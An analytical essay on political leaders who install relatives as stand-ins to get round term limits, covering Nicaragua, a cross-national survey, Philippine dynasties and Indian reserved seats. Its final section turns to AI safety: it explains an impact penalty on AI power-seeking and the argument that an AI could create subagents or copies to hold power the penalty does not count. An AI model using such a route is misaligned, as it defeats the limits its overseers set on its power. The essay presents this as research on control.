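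The roles have therefore partly reversed. Ortega now does for Murillo some of what a stand-in does for a patron, by appearing at ceremonies and lending his name to her decisions. The comparison isn't exact, because he did not take office on her behalf and nobody supposes that he planned this. But a patron who chose a relative to carry on his rule could, after some years, end up being used by others in a similar way.

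Ortega has less to fear from Murillo than rulers usually have from a named heir. An heir normally gains as soon as the ruler dies, but Murillo could lose power. While Ortega lives, officers who defy her also seem to defy him, and his death would end that protection. She therefore has a strong reason to keep him alive and, from time to time, in public view.

Manuel Orozco, a political scientist and critic of the government, expects the regime to survive Ortega's death but with Murillo's authority weakened. He thinks army officers, business leaders and Sandinistas who are lukewarm about her would test her position, and she would have to bargain with them or become more repressive. Cetcam interprets the recent purges of judges and police officers, and the swearing-in of thousands of volunteer police, as preparation for Ortega's death.

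The party's history gives these doubts some support. Brownlee found that parties that predated the ruler were less willing to accept a hereditary successor, and Fonseca's Sandinista Front is older than Ortega's leadership of it. But Ortega and Murillo have had two decades to remove anyone who might object, and Solís himself sees nobody in the party with enough influence to replace the family.

### Laureano Ortega Murillo

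Analysts usually name the couple's son Laureano, 43, as Murillo's likely successor. He is a trained opera singer and, officially, a presidential adviser on investment, trade and international cooperation. In practice he handles much of Nicaragua's relations with China and Russia, and Confidencial calls him the de facto foreign minister.

The officials who travel with Laureano show his position. Infobae's *Laureano Ortega Murillo inaugura embajada en Minsk* (2026) reports that he opened a Nicaraguan embassy in Belarus on 26 November 2026 as the co-presidents' special representative, with the trade minister and the national treasurer in his delegation. His brother Maurice was in China that week as the presidency's delegate for sport, according to Infobae's *La diplomacia familiar del régimen de Nicaragua* (2026). Laureano's work covers loans, trade and relations with the government's main allies,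 which would be better preparation for the presidency than sport.

The claim that his parents are preparing Laureano to succeed them comes mainly from opponents. Félix Maradiaga, an opposition politician whom the government expelled in 2023, said Laureano was on a list of possible presidential designates and took this as confirmation of a planned dynasty (quoted in Crónica, 2026). Chamorro suspects that the October amendment is related to both Ortega's health and a formal role for Laureano in foreign policy. He thought it odd that the Assembly passed it separately when a larger set of amendments was already under way. As of 1 December, the second vote had not taken place, and no designate could take office.

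Laureano has no election victory or revolutionary record of his own, whereas Ilham Aliyev was at least prime minister when he succeeded his father in Azerbaijan. Some long-time observers doubt that the party would accept Laureano. Dora María Téllez, a former Sandinista commander and prominent critic of Ortega, doubts that Murillo wants a successor at all. She told Selser and Oré that Murillo "doesn't want to compete even with one of her children".

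Murillo is 75, though, and may not outlive her husband. If she died first, Article 124 would leave Ortega as sole president for the rest of the term, and he would need someone else to govern for him. Laureano would be an obvious choice, and making him a designate now would prepare for that possibility. Since the presidency decides a designate's duties, Murillo could give her son the title without any power he could use against her.

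## How often presidents use relatives, and how often it works

The cases in Alabama, Argentina and Nicaragua are well known because the wife got into office, so they can't show how often leaders try to use a relative or how often they fail. Versteeg and colleagues made what they believe is the first worldwide survey of term-limit evasion to include failures. They looked at nearly every country that has had a presidential term limit since 2000 and found 234 dates, across 106 countries, when a president's last permitted term was due to end by August 2018. They wrote a memo on each country, recording whether the president tried to stay, by what method, and what happened.

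They found sixty attempts to stay in office. They report that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms tried to stay, or about half outside the strongest democracies. Sixty is only 26% of the 234 presidents, so presumably many of the others had lost office or died before the limit applied. A president can also appear twice. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia reached one limit in 2006, amended the constitution, and reached another in 2010.

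| Main method | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Asking the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Installing a successor the president can control | 6 | 33% |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 100% |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 100% |

Most presidents who wanted to stay tried to keep the office themselves. Only one attempt in ten relied mainly on a successor (the faithful-agent strategy). The survey describes three cases in which that successor was a relative, about 1% of the 234 dates.

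### Five attempts or six

The survey gives two different totals for attempts at the faithful-agent strategy. Its introduction puts the failure rate at two-thirds, which matches the table's two successes in six attempts. But the section on the strategy counts two successes in five attempts. Versteeg and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Five is the more useful number because readers can check the five successions discussed in the section, although these are not explicitly identified as the five counted.

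| Case | Stand-in | Relation to the president | Did the stand-in take office? | Did the president keep control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2002 | Uhuru Kenyatta | None | No, he lost the election | No |
| Azerbaijan, 2003 | Ilham Aliyev | Son | Yes | Probably not |
| Russia, 2008 | Dmitry Medvedev | None | Yes | Yes |
| Guatemala, 2011 | Sandra Torres | Wife, then ex-wife | No, the courts barred her | No |
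| Zimbabwe, 2017 | Grace Mugabe | Wife | No, her husband fell first | No |

Three of the five are relatives, but this does not show that presidents prefer relatives to allies. The survey counts only successors the public sees as easy to control, so a president's wife can be counted just because she is his wife, while an equally obedient minister with a long career may be left out.

### Azerbaijan: a success for the family

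The two successes are Putin's arrangement with Medvedev and the Aliyev succession, and only the first clearly left the old president in charge.

Heydar Aliyev came to power in Azerbaijan in a 1993 election. In 2002, he pushed through constitutional amendments, one of which made the prime minister the successor if a president died in office. Once his son Ilham was prime minister, he would have become president even if Heydar had died before the 2003 election. Versteeg and colleagues report that Ilham was effectively governing the country by then.

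The son therefore had control before he took office, and his father had little power left to preserve. The father was dying and would have needed a successor even without a term limit, so the limit may not have been the main reason for the handover either.

If success means that the patron went on governing, using a relative succeeded in none of three cases, and the strategy as a whole succeeded one time in five.

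### Guatemala: a court stops the candidate

Guatemala's constitution limited Álvaro Colom, who took office in 2008, to a single four-year term. His wife, Sandra Torres, divorced him to escape the ban on presidents' relatives running for president, but the electoral tribunal still rejected her candidacy. An appeal court ordered the tribunal to accept it, but the Supreme Court reversed that order.

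Versteeg and colleagues mention Torres while arguing that family successions can provoke a political backlash. But judges kept her off the 2011 ballot, so voters had no chance to reject her that year. She reached the presidential run-off in 2015 and lost. That defeat may reflect her appeal as a candidate, but it came too late to show how voters would have treated a president's wife running to replace him.

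The case is also hard to reconcile with one of the survey's main conclusions, that Colombia's Constitutional Court is the only court to have halted an evasion attempt. If Colom's plan was an evasion attempt, Guatemala's Supreme Court halted one too. Versteeg and colleagues' narrower claim, that only the Colombian court has stopped a president from running for another term himself, is easier to defend.

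### Zimbabwe: the president loses his own job

Robert Mugabe had ruled Zimbabwe for 37 years when his party turned against him for choosing his wife, Grace, as his successor. The army moved against him in November 2017, and he resigned within days.

Mugabe lost more than a patron usually risks, because he might have stayed in office if he had not tried to promote his wife. Colom, for example, would have had to leave office whatever happened to Torres.

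It is doubtful that this was an attempt to get around a term limit. Zimbabwe's 2013 constitution allowed two five-year terms and did not count earlier ones, so Mugabe could have run again in 2018. Like Ortega, he did not need his wife to get past a limit. He was 93, and his age was a more pressing reason to name a successor. The survey counts a president in the year his last permitted term ends, which for Mugabe would have been after the survey closed. The survey may include the case only as an illustration, in which case its discussion omits one of the five attempts it counted.

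### Whether family provokes a backlash

Versteeg and colleagues warn that the president's party or the public may object to a relative, however loyal. This trade-off is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin.

Zimbabwe is their only example of a party revolt over a relative. Kinship may not have been the cause, since Moi's party in Kenya split over a man who was not related to him. Any successor disappoints the other people who wanted the job. A wife who has never held office may anger them more than a colleague would, but two cases are too few to show how much more.

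On the public, the survey cites Torres, whom the courts stopped, and Hillary Clinton, whose husband had left office many years before she ran. Voters in many countries do elect leaders' relatives. The political scientist James Loxton points out in *Political nepo babies* (University of Sydney, 2024) that members of the Nehru-Gandhi family were prime minister of India for all but four of its first 42 years of independence.

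Jalalzai and Rincker found in *Dynasties Still Run the World* that of 1,029 presidents and prime ministers who held office between 2000 and 2017, 119 (12%) came from a political family, meaning they were related by blood or marriage to someone in politics. According to The Conversation's *Dynasties still run the world*, which reports the same research, 11 of 88 Latin American leaders were related to other presidents. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 9% of leaders came from a political family, but 18 of those 29 were related to a former president or prime minister.

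These figures cover only people who reached office, so they don't show how many relatives tried and lost. Most of the leaders also weren't standing in for anyone. George W. Bush, another of Loxton's examples, became president eight years after his father left office. Still, the figures suggest that voters don't generally object to a famous surname.

Voters may object to the patron rather than the family name. Uhuru Kenyatta is one of the 18 African leaders because his father was Kenya's first president. He lost in 2002 as Moi's chosen successor, then won with the same surname in 2013 and 2017, when he was no longer Moi's ally. He was also older and more experienced by 2013, so the change of patron may not fully explain his wins, but his 2002 defeat is poor evidence that voters object to family names.

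### What five cases can support

Five attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate. Even if they were a random sample, which they are not, two successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85% (95% confidence interval). Relatives succeeded in one of three attempts and allies in one of two, but relatives would have had the better record if Guatemala's Supreme Court had let Torres run and she had won.

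The low success rate also doesn't show that using a successor is a worse method than amending the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues note that powerful presidents usually choose amendment because it puts them on the firmest legal ground. Those who turn to a successor may do so because they are too weak to amend the constitution, and an unpopular president might well have failed by any method. Moi first proposed delaying the election until Kenya had a new constitution, and chose Kenyatta only after leaders of his own party refused to support the delay.

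Success also means different things for the two methods. A president who amends the constitution succeeds only if he is still president afterwards, while Azerbaijan counts as a successful use of a relative even though the former president was probably no longer governing.

In all three failures that Versteeg and colleagues describe, the stand-in never took office. They stress the risk that a successor will be disloyal once in power, but a relative's loyalty helps least with getting the stand-in into office.

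The survey offers almost no evidence on whether relatives are more obedient than allies. Medvedev, an ally, stayed loyal for a full term. Ilham Aliyev's father died only a few weeks after Ilham succeeded him, too soon to tell whether Ilham would have obeyed him.

### Attempts that never enter the count

Néstor Kirchner is not among the survey's faithful-agent cases. For countries with a two-term limit, the survey looks at the end of the second term, and he left after his first. Argentina comes up instead because of talk in 2012 of a third term for Cristina Fernández de Kirchner. Versteeg and colleagues say in their main text that they do not code this as an attempt, since she never acted on it or appeared to support it. But in a footnote they include her as the only woman in a total of 54 attempts.

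The survey counts Nicaragua as a successful use of the courts, because a 2009 ruling let Ortega run again, and mentions Murillo's vice-presidency only in passing. Alabama falls outside the survey's period and concerns a governor. So none of the three cases in which a wife took office adds to the record of the faithful-agent strategy.

Other attempts may leave no public trace. Versteeg and colleagues assess informal proposals by whether the president took concrete steps and whether the idea caused unrest. A president who privately asks party leaders about nominating his wife, and drops the idea when they object, would probably meet neither test. We know that Jerry Rawlings of Ghana wanted to stay past his limit only because he later admitted it, saying he took it no further because he knew it would fail. Constitutional bans on relatives must also discourage some presidents from trying.

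The survey's success rate would be lower if it could count these abandoned plans as failures. But it may also miss some successes, because the public would not recognize a stand-in who seems independent and whose patron hides his influence, so the case would not qualify. Nobody knows which kind of omission is more common.

### Newer data on relatives

Later datasets cover parts of this question but do not settle it. *Regular Turnover Details*, which Amanda Licht introduced in 2022, records how each leader left office and how their successor was connected to them. The University of Göttingen lists it as covering 1960 to 2015, a much longer period than the survey's. Its description distinguishes political heirs from challengers, but an heir in that sense could be a son or a party colleague. *Incumbent takeovers* groups avoiding term limits with other ways leaders expand their power, such as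 closing parliament, so its category is too broad for comparing types of successor.

The most relevant newer work, *When Do First Ladies Run for Office?* (Arana Araya and Guerrero Valencia, 2022), covers 90 former first ladies in 18 Latin American countries who were eligible to run between 1999 and 2016. Twenty of them ran, making 26 bids for the presidency, the vice-presidency or Congress. Guerrero Valencia reports elsewhere that 19 of the 26 succeeded. That success rate is far higher than the survey's, but it includes bids for Congress, and a seat there would not let a former president go on running the government.

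Even this count leaves out candidates whose campaigns ended early. Guerrero names Margarita Zavala, who withdrew from Mexico's presidential race in 2018, and Cristiana Chamorro, whom the Nicaraguan government arrested in 2021 before she could run against Ortega.

Arana Araya and Guerrero Valencia object to the habit of treating first ladies who run for office as delegates of their husbands. They found that first ladies who had already held elected office were more likely to run as soon as they left the executive branch, and they argue that such women are politicians using the role to advance their own careers. Cristina Kirchner fits this pattern, since she had been a legislator for years before her husband became president. But the finding is also consistent with presidents using their wives as stand-ins, because a president looking for a stand-in would do better with a wife who had won elections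 before.

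## Local offices: evidence from the Philippines and India

Too few presidents have tried to govern through a relative for anyone to know how often it succeeds, but local politics offers many more cases. In the Philippines, more than 200 congressional districts, about 80 provinces and nearly 1,500 municipalities hold elections every three years under the same term limit. Politicians who reach the limit often have a wife, son or daughter run in their place.

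The Philippine constitution of 1987, adopted after the fall of Ferdinand Marcos's dictatorship, limits members of the House of Representatives, governors and mayors to three consecutive three-year terms. They must then leave that office for at least one term, but can run for a different office immediately. The first officeholders reached the limit in 1998.

The same constitution requires the state to prohibit political dynasties (families with several members in elected office) but leaves Congress to define them. *Supreme Court presses Congress to enact anti-dynasty law* (2026) reports that the drafters could not agree on which relatives and which offices to cover. The House passed a bill in June 2026. According to *Breaking or Bending Dynasties?* (Ang-Tan and Vinarao, 2026), the bill does not explicitly ban relatives from succeeding each other. The Senate had still not passed its own version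 in late September, according to *After SC nudge, Senate to seek urgent tag for anti-dynasty bill* (2026).

At least one of the drafters, Jose Nolledo, foresaw that politicians would have relatives run in their place. In 1986 he described a governor at the end of his last term asking his son to run while the governor still controlled the government's facilities (quoted in Mendoza, Banaag and colleagues, 2020, *Term Limits and Political Dynasties in the Philippines*). Nolledo supported term limits but wanted a ban on dynasties to go with them.

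### Whether the family stays when the politician leaves

Querubin (2013), in *Political Reform and Elite Persistence*, collected election results for 6,920 candidates for Congress and governor from 1946 to 2007. He identified relatives by matching surnames within each province.

A relative succeeded 36 (43%) of the 83 congressmen whom the term limit barred from reelection in 1998. Over the four elections from 1998 to 2007, relatives succeeded 87 of 218 term-limited congressmen, or 40%. Querubin's total is 31%, but it includes 62 congressmen whose successors had not yet been elected. Relatives succeeded 21 of 73 term-limited governors, or 29%.

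Term-limited governors had less need than congressmen for a relative to stand in for them because they could more easily move to another office. Most provinces contain several congressional districts, so a governor could choose which one to run in, while the congressmen from those districts had only one governorship to compete for. About 40% of term-limited governors went straight to Congress or the Senate, while only 15% of term-limited congressmen became governors or senators.

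Some of these families would have held on without the limit and others would have lost, so the counts don't show what the limit changed. Querubin therefore compares politicians in their third term with politicians in their second. Neither group faced a limit before Marcos imposed martial law in 1972, but since 1987 only the third-term group has had to leave. If third-term politicians became much less likely to stay on than second-term ones after 1987, the limit is the probable cause.

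He then repeats the comparison with broader definitions of staying on. The table gives the estimated effect of the limit in percentage points. "Any top office" means the House, the Senate or a governorship, and an asterisk marks an estimate not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Who stays in power | Congressmen | Governors |
|---|---|---|
| The politician, in the same office next term | −56 | −64 |
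| The politician, in any top office next term | −47 | −23* |
| The politician or a relative, in the same office next term | −25 | −36* |
| The politician or a relative, in any top office next term | −15* | −5* |
| The politician or a relative, in any top office at any later time | +1* | −5* |

The term limit's effect on who holds the seat is roughly half as large when measured for families instead of individuals. When other offices are counted as well, no significant effect remains, which is Querubin's main result. He writes that the effect on congressmen's families falls by more than 80%, but this is true only when he excludes city districts. It falls by 73% when they are included.

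A statistically insignificant result does not rule out a real effect. For congressmen's families, the data are consistent with anything from a 33-percentage-point fall in the chance of staying in office to a 3-point rise. The estimates for governors' families are even less precise because Querubin had only 272 observations.

One of Querubin's own checks also casts some doubt on the result for Congress. Terms lasted four years before 1972 and three years after 1987, so a third-term congressman had served twelve years in the earlier period but nine in the later one. When Querubin compares the later third-term politicians with earlier second-term ones, who had served eight years, he estimates that the limit lowers the family's chance of keeping any top office by 34 points, which is clearly significant. He advises caution because this check has to include first-term politicians, who may differ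 in other ways.

The long-run result is firmer. The term limit's estimated effect on whether a congressman's family ever held a top office again is close to zero, with a plausible range of about 12 percentage points either side. But the congressmen themselves were 32 percentage points less likely to return to any of these offices. Some may have come back after 2007, when the data end, and many ran for mayor, an office Querubin did not track. Even so, the limit seems to have ended a good number of political careers but done little to remove the families from office.

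Philippine families did well at keeping seats, but the patrons did less well at returning to office. Election results cannot show who kept control.

### Surnames and the other changes of 1987

Matching surnames is a more reliable way to find relatives in the Philippines than in countries where thousands of unrelated people share a name, because of a decree of 1849. The Spanish governor, Narciso Clavería, was annoyed that so many people had chosen the names of saints, so he drew up a catalogue of 61,000 surnames and had officials assign different ones to different towns. Filipinos also carry both parents' family names, and a married woman adds her husband's, so the method can find wives and in-laws.

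Labonne, Parsa and Querubin (2020), in *Political Dynasties, Term Limits and Female Political Representation*, report that about 5% of matches among candidates for provincial office are false. At that rate, perhaps two of the 36 people counted as relatives who took over seats in 1998 were unrelated to their predecessors. False matches would make the term limit look weaker than it is, because they matter only when a seat changes hands, which the limit forces to happen. But the error is too small to explain the results.

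The effects of other changes around 1987 are harder to rule out. Regular elections had stopped for fifteen years. The new constitution shortened terms and put all elections on the same day. Local governments gained more power over money in 1991, and members of Congress got funds to spend in their districts. Television also spread, which probably helped politicians already in office. The comparison between second-term and third-term politicians removes only effects that were equal for both groups, so any change that helped third-term politicians more could still affect the result.

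Incumbents did become more likely to win re-election. The share of new congressmen who reached a third consecutive term rose from 24% before 1972 to 48% after 1987. For governors, it rose from 10% to 41%. Querubin suggests that strong challengers now wait for the limit to open the seat instead of running against an incumbent. If so, the politicians who reach a third term are weaker on average than they used to be, and more of them would have lost the next election even without the limit. Querubin's method would count those losses as effects of the limit, so the true effect on families may be even smaller than his estimates.

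The same change helps a patron. He faces little competition for nine years and knows from the start when he must leave, so he has time to prepare a relative. But, as with presidents, only some of his votes transfer. After 1987, congressmen running for re-election won about 40 percentage points more of the vote than other candidates, while relatives of a sitting congressman won about 13 points more. Governors' relatives did better, with an advantage of about 20 points, compared with 35 for the governors themselves. These figures include only people who chose to run, who presumably thought they had a good chance.

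### Keeping a seat warm or starting a career

Filipinos use the word "benchwarmer" for a relative who holds a seat for one term until the term-limited officeholder may run again. Antonio Cuenco represented a district of Cebu City until 1998, when he reached the limit. His wife, Nancy, won the seat and held it until 2001. She then left politics, and he returned to the seat for another nine years.

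Pedro Romualdo, of the small island province of Camiguin, also reached the limit in Congress in 1998, but he became governor instead of waiting. His son Jurdin took the seat in Congress, so the family now held two offices instead of one. In 2007, when both had reached their limits, they exchanged offices.

Only Nancy Cuenco gave up an office she could have kept, since she was free to run again in 2001. Jurdin Romualdo returned the congressional seat in the year the law required him to leave it, and he got the governorship in exchange, so the swap is weak evidence of whether he would have stepped aside for his father. The swap also shows a weakness in the Philippine limit, which applies to each office separately, unlike Argentina's rule for presidents and vice-presidents. Two relatives with two offices can therefore alternate without either sitting out a term.

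Querubin considers the Romualdos' pattern the more common one. The Zubiris of Bukidnon increased the number of offices they held. When José Zubiri Jr. reached his limit in Congress in 1998, his son Juan replaced him, and José became governor in 2001. In 2007 Juan moved to the Senate and his brother took over the congressional seat, so three members of the family held office at once.

Mendoza and colleagues found that the share of Philippine governors with a relative in office at the same time rose from 41% in 1988 to 80% in 2019. Among mayors, it rose from 26% to 53%. In 2019 Imee Marcos, the former dictator's daughter, argued that term limits had caused dynasties to multiply and that the country should abolish them. Mendoza and colleagues reply that abolishing the limits would let established families keep their posts for longer. They also blame weak parties and the lack of a law against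 dynasties. It is impossible to tell from their figures how much of the growth term limits caused, because the whole country had the same limit throughout.

### Women who took over from barred mayors

Women led 9% of Philippine municipalities in 1988 and 21% in 2010. The biggest jump came in 1998, the first year in which the term limit removed any mayors. Labonne and colleagues tested whether the limit caused the increase, using data from 1,491 municipalities over seven elections. They compared elections in which the limit had just removed the mayor with other elections, allowing for lasting differences between municipalities and for national trends.

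When the term limit forced a mayor out, a woman was 17 percentage points more likely to run and almost 11 points more likely to win. About 42% of municipalities lost their mayor to the limit in 1998, so the second estimate implies a rise of a little over 4 points in the national share of women mayors that year, compared with an actual rise of 6 points.

Almost nine in ten municipalities reached the limit at some point, so the comparison depends mainly on when they reached it. Municipalities about to lose their mayor had not already been electing more women, which supports the view that the limit caused the change.

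Labonne and colleagues also compared municipalities where the mayor narrowly won a third race with those where the mayor narrowly lost. Luck decides many close elections, so the two groups should be similar, except that three years later only the winners face the limit. Where the margin had been under 10 percentage points, a woman was about 12 points more likely to win the next election if the mayor had won the third race. With margins under 5 points, the estimate falls to between 7 and 8 points and is less certain, because only 270 races were that close.

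The increase came entirely from the mayors' own relatives. When the limit applied, a female relative of the mayor was 16 percentage points more likely to win, while women from outside political families were no more likely to win than before. Still, about a quarter of the women who won seats opened by the limit in 1998 were not related to the departing mayor.

The mayoral data also allow a rough estimate of how often patrons succeed. The limit raised the chance that a relative of the mayor would run by 47 percentage points and the chance that one would win by 34. If the same families account for both increases, about seven in ten of the relatives who ran because of the limit won. The few relatives of presidents who ran won less often. A mayor's relative faces a smaller electorate and probably weaker parties, and a mayor with little chance of passing on the seat may not put up a relative at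 all.

### Why so many of them were women

Women made up 15% of the relatives who ran to succeed a mayor before the limit applied to anyone, and 45% of the relatives who ran for seats that the limit had opened. The limit therefore increased both the number of relatives who ran and the share of them who were women.

Labonne and colleagues calculate how much each effect would have contributed on its own. The chance that any relative ran rose by 46 or 47 percentage points. If 15% of these extra candidates had been women, the chance of a female relative running would have risen by 7 points (0.46 × 0.15). If the chance of any relative running had stayed at 8% but the share of women had risen by 30 points, the increase would have been only 2 points (0.08 × 0.30). The actual increase was 24 points. Most of it therefore came from the two changes combined, as many more relatives ran and nearly half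 of them were now women.

Labonne and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher share of women. The first is age. A mayor who retires at 70 probably has a grown son, but a term limit can remove a mayor at 50 whose sons are under 21, the minimum age for candidates. Using birth statistics and assuming three children per family, they simulate mayors who always choose a son if one is old enough. The simulation predicts a male successor 54% of the time, close to the real figure. But they did not know the mayors' ages and assumed the ages were spread evenly between 45 and 64, so the close match may be partly luck.

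Their main example fits the explanation less well than they suggest. Jejomar Binay, the mayor of Makati, reached the term limit in 1998 at the age of 55. His son was 20, a year too young to run, and Binay's wife Elenita ran and won. She stepped aside in 2001, Binay returned for three more terms, and in 2010 his son succeeded him. But Binay also had daughters aged 25 and 23 in 1998, both old enough to run. The lack of an eligible son may explain why a woman replaced him, but not why his wife ran instead of a daughter. She may have been the stronger candidate, or he may have trusted her more to give the office back.

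The other explanation is that patrons choose women because they expect them to step aside. Labonne and colleagues cite surveys in which 60% of Filipinos agreed that men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, and 56% that men make better political leaders. A family that holds these views may regard a daughter's interrupted career as a smaller loss than a son's. A woman may also find it harder to refuse to hand the office back, even if she wants to keep it. The mayors' behaviour fits this explanation, but nobody asked them why they left.

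### Who gave the office back

Women who replaced a relative left office sooner than other mayors did.

| Mayors | Share who served only one term |
|---|---|
| Women who replaced a relative barred by the limit | 58% |
| Women from outside political families who won a seat opened by the limit | 45% |
| Men who won a seat opened by the limit | 38% |
| Women who won in other elections | 37% |

Many of these women left office after one term without being voted out. In 1998, about 100 women took over from a relative whom the term limit had barred from running again. In 2001, 59 of them chose not to run for re-election, although the law allowed them two more terms.

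Labonne and colleagues count someone as a benchwarmer only if the former mayor returned to office immediately afterwards. They found 114 benchwarmers, of whom 80 were women. Benchwarmers made up 31% of the women who had replaced a barred relative, compared with 10% of the men. These percentages imply about 600 such successions in all, so the former mayor returned immediately in roughly one case in five.

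A return rate of one in five does not show how many relatives refused to leave, because some patrons had moved to a higher office or retired, and others may have wanted the relative to have a full career, as Binay apparently did with his son. To measure loyalty, we would need to know how many patrons wanted the seat back and asked for it. The men's lower rate is ambiguous for the same reason.

The figures nevertheless support part of the theory. These women often give up office on time, where the patron can lawfully return after only three years. The patron therefore gains a lot by returning, and the relative does not have to wait long for that return. Elenita Binay and Nancy Cuenco both gave up office on time, a decision Cristina Fernández de Kirchner never had to make.

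The studies can't show that relatives are more reliable than allies. Surname matching does not identify a loyal deputy who held the mayor's seat for one term, so the studies have no success rate for allies to compare with that of relatives. The data also group wives, sisters and daughters together, so they can't show whether a spouse is a safer choice than other relatives.

### Relatives who run against each other

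A family can keep a seat even when its patron loses to a relative he opposed. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism found several districts where relatives had registered to run against each other in the May 2025 elections.

In the fifth district of Iloilo, Congressman Raul Tupas was leaving office, and his wife, Binky, ran for his seat against her brother-in-law Niel Tupas Jr. In the second district of Nueva Ecija, Micaela Violago, the wife of the sitting congressman, faced her brother, Mario Salvador. In La Union, Joy Ortega challenged a cousin who already held the seat.

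PCIJ expected such contests to keep the seat in the family, and Querubin's method would count them as family continuity. If Niel Tupas won, the surname would match, even though Raul Tupas would have failed if he wanted his wife to succeed him. Some of this continuity in the statistics may therefore come from races in which an officeholder's preferred successor lost to another relative, but nobody has counted how much.

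In both contests involving a congressman's wife, the challenger was a brother or brother-in-law. This fits the prediction that other relatives break away more readily than spouses. But PCIJ was looking for rivalries, so its examples don't show how common rivalries are. None of the examples involves a stand-in refusing to return a seat to the patron.

PCIJ also found couples cooperating. In Marikina, Mayor Marcelino Teodoro ran for the House seat that his wife, Maan, held, and she ran for mayor. In the city's other district, Miro Quimbo ran for the seat of his wife, Stella, who ran for mayor against Maan Teodoro. A stand-in finds it easier to give up her seat if her patron can offer her another office, so he needs less loyalty from her than Nancy Cuenco's husband did.

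### What the budgets show about obedience

Labonne and colleagues come closest to testing what stand-ins do in office. Using public accounts from 2000 to 2009, they looked at municipalities where a relative had replaced a male mayor and compared the budgets of the women who took over with those of the men who did.

In a survey of 3,400 households in twelve municipalities, women wanted more money for health and education than men did, and less for roads. If women mayors shared those priorities and acted on them, their spending should have shifted. But having a female rather than a male relative in charge made no measurable difference to the share of the budget spent on health and education, which averaged about 11%. It also made no measurable difference to revenue or local taxes.

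Labonne and colleagues suggest that the women may have shared their families' aims or had too little time in office to change much, either of which would suit a patron. But the women may also have had little freedom to change budgets, since about 82% of municipal revenue came from national government transfers. The study also compares female relatives with male relatives, and their budgets would be similar whether both groups followed the former mayor or both ignored him.

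A better test would compare a municipality's decisions before and after the stand-in took office, especially on matters the patron cares about personally, such as who gets jobs and contracts.

### Seats reserved for women in India

India reserves a share of its village council headships for women. The reservation rotates, so a headship reserved for a woman at one election is usually open to men again at a later one. A man who heads a village when its headship becomes reserved cannot run, and he may have his wife run instead.

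This resembles a consecutive term limit, since the man can come back, but a reservation can remove him after a single term, while a term limit removes only people who have won several elections. A reservation also excludes his sons and brothers, so a patron who wants to use a relative has to choose a woman. Reservations exist so that women will govern, and a wife who takes orders from her husband directly defeats that purpose. A term limit is meant to remove one person and usually does not specify who should come next.

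The Indian system is also easier to study. In 2004, Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo published an analysis of reservations that were randomly assigned to villages. The reserved villages should therefore have been much like the rest at the start, so later differences in policy can be attributed to the reservation. In the Philippines, by contrast, every barred politician had won three times in a row.

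Labonne and colleagues summarise the Indian findings because they seem to contradict their own. Of the women who gained office through reservations, 17% were married to a former village head or councillor. The women reported governing with their husbands' help and were more likely to say they would not run again. In these respects they resembled Philippine benchwarmers, but they chose different policies from men, and their example had lasting effects on other women.

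Labonne and colleagues think the route to office may explain this, because a woman who wins a reserved seat has a reason, and perhaps a mandate, to pay attention to what women want, unlike a woman whose family puts her up to keep its hold on the mayor's office. This is plausible, but the 17% figure suggests a simpler explanation. More than four-fifths of the Indian women were not the wives of former officeholders, although some may have been related to one in another way. Even if every wife had done just what her husband wanted, the other women could have produced the difference in policy. By contrast, all of the Philippine women in the budget comparison had replaced a relative.

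Other Indian research cited by Labonne and colleagues also suggests that it matters which women win. Irma Clots-Figueras found in 2011 that women legislators from lower castes, but not those from higher castes, were more likely to pass laws favourable to women. Guilhem Cassan and Lore Vandewalle found in 2017 that reserving seats for women increased the representation of low-caste groups, which they linked to stricter traditional norms for high-caste women. In those villages, a reservation could take power away from the group that had held it because that group's women were less likely to run, a problem Philippine mayors seldom had.

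The Indian results therefore show that women in reserved seats, as a group, behave differently from the men they replace, but not how the wives of former village heads behave. A husband's help is also hard to interpret, because a new village head might want advice from someone who knows the job and still make the decisions herself. Researchers would have to study the wives separately from the other women to find out whether they make their own decisions.

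## Copies of an AI system as a way round a limit on its power

A term limit binds one person, so a patron can obey it while his wife holds the office. Researchers trying to limit the power of AI systems have run into a similar problem. Suppose an AI system loses points whenever its own ability to get things done grows. If it creates a subagent, a separate system that acts in the world, the penalty may not count what the subagent can do. The subagent could be a copy of the original, which seems likely to be a more dependable stand-in than a spouse.

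AI researchers identified the subagent problem independently, not through a comparison with term limits. Most of their work on it is theoretical, and the experiments on how models treat their copies are recent and small.

### A penalty on gaining power

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty called attainable utility preservation. They were worried about designers who give a system the wrong goal and notice too late. A factory robot might break expensive equipment before anyone corrects its instructions. Their remedy is to make the system lose points for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals, which they call auxiliary goals:

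PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where:

- s is the current situation and a is the action the system is considering;
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing;
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the system could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible;
- R(s, a) is the reward for the main task;
- λ sets how heavily the penalty counts;
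- SCALE(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which stops the units of the auxiliary goals from mattering.

The system compares what it could achieve after acting with what it could achieve after doing nothing, and loses points for any difference. Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing, and picking up a tool would change these values to 13 and 9. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in the paper, the robot loses 0.67 × 4/20, or about 0.13 points.

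The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, because a robot that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

Turner and colleagues tested the idea in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. They usually gave the agent 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, but five were enough to make it avoid side effects. One version still disabled its off-switch, because it looked only one step ahead and the shutdown was two steps away.

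### Why a subagent defeats the penalty

Each Q in the formula measures what the original system could do. Stuart Armstrong argued in a February 2020 post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, that a subagent can therefore hold power that the penalty does not measure.

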